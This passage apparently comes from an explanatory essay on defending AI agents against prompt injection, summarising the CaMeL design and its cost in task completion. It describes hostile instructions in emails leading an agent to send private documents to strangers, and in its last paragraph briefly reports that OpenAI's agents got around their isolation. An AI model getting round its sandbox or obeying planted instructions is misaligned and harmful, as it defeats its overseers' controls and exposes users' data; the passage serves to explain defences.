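*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) measured how much a stricter limit reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. Its system, CaMeL, protects an agent from hostile instructions hidden in emails or web pages. One model plans the task using only the user's request. Another reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending a private document to an address that appeared in a stranger's email. An agent with these protections completed 77 per cent of the tasks in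 a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for one without them.

A bank could easily accept a loss of seven percentage points, but a customer who cares only about results might go elsewhere. The test also used fairly short office tasks, so the loss could be larger for open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance what the agent will need.

These limits reduce what a system can do, but they don't remove the persistence it learned in training, which helped OpenAI's agents get around their isolation. A limit written into the instructions works only if the model follows it. Separate software can enforce a limit even when the model ignores its instructions, but that software has to withstand a system that is very good at finding weaknesses in software.
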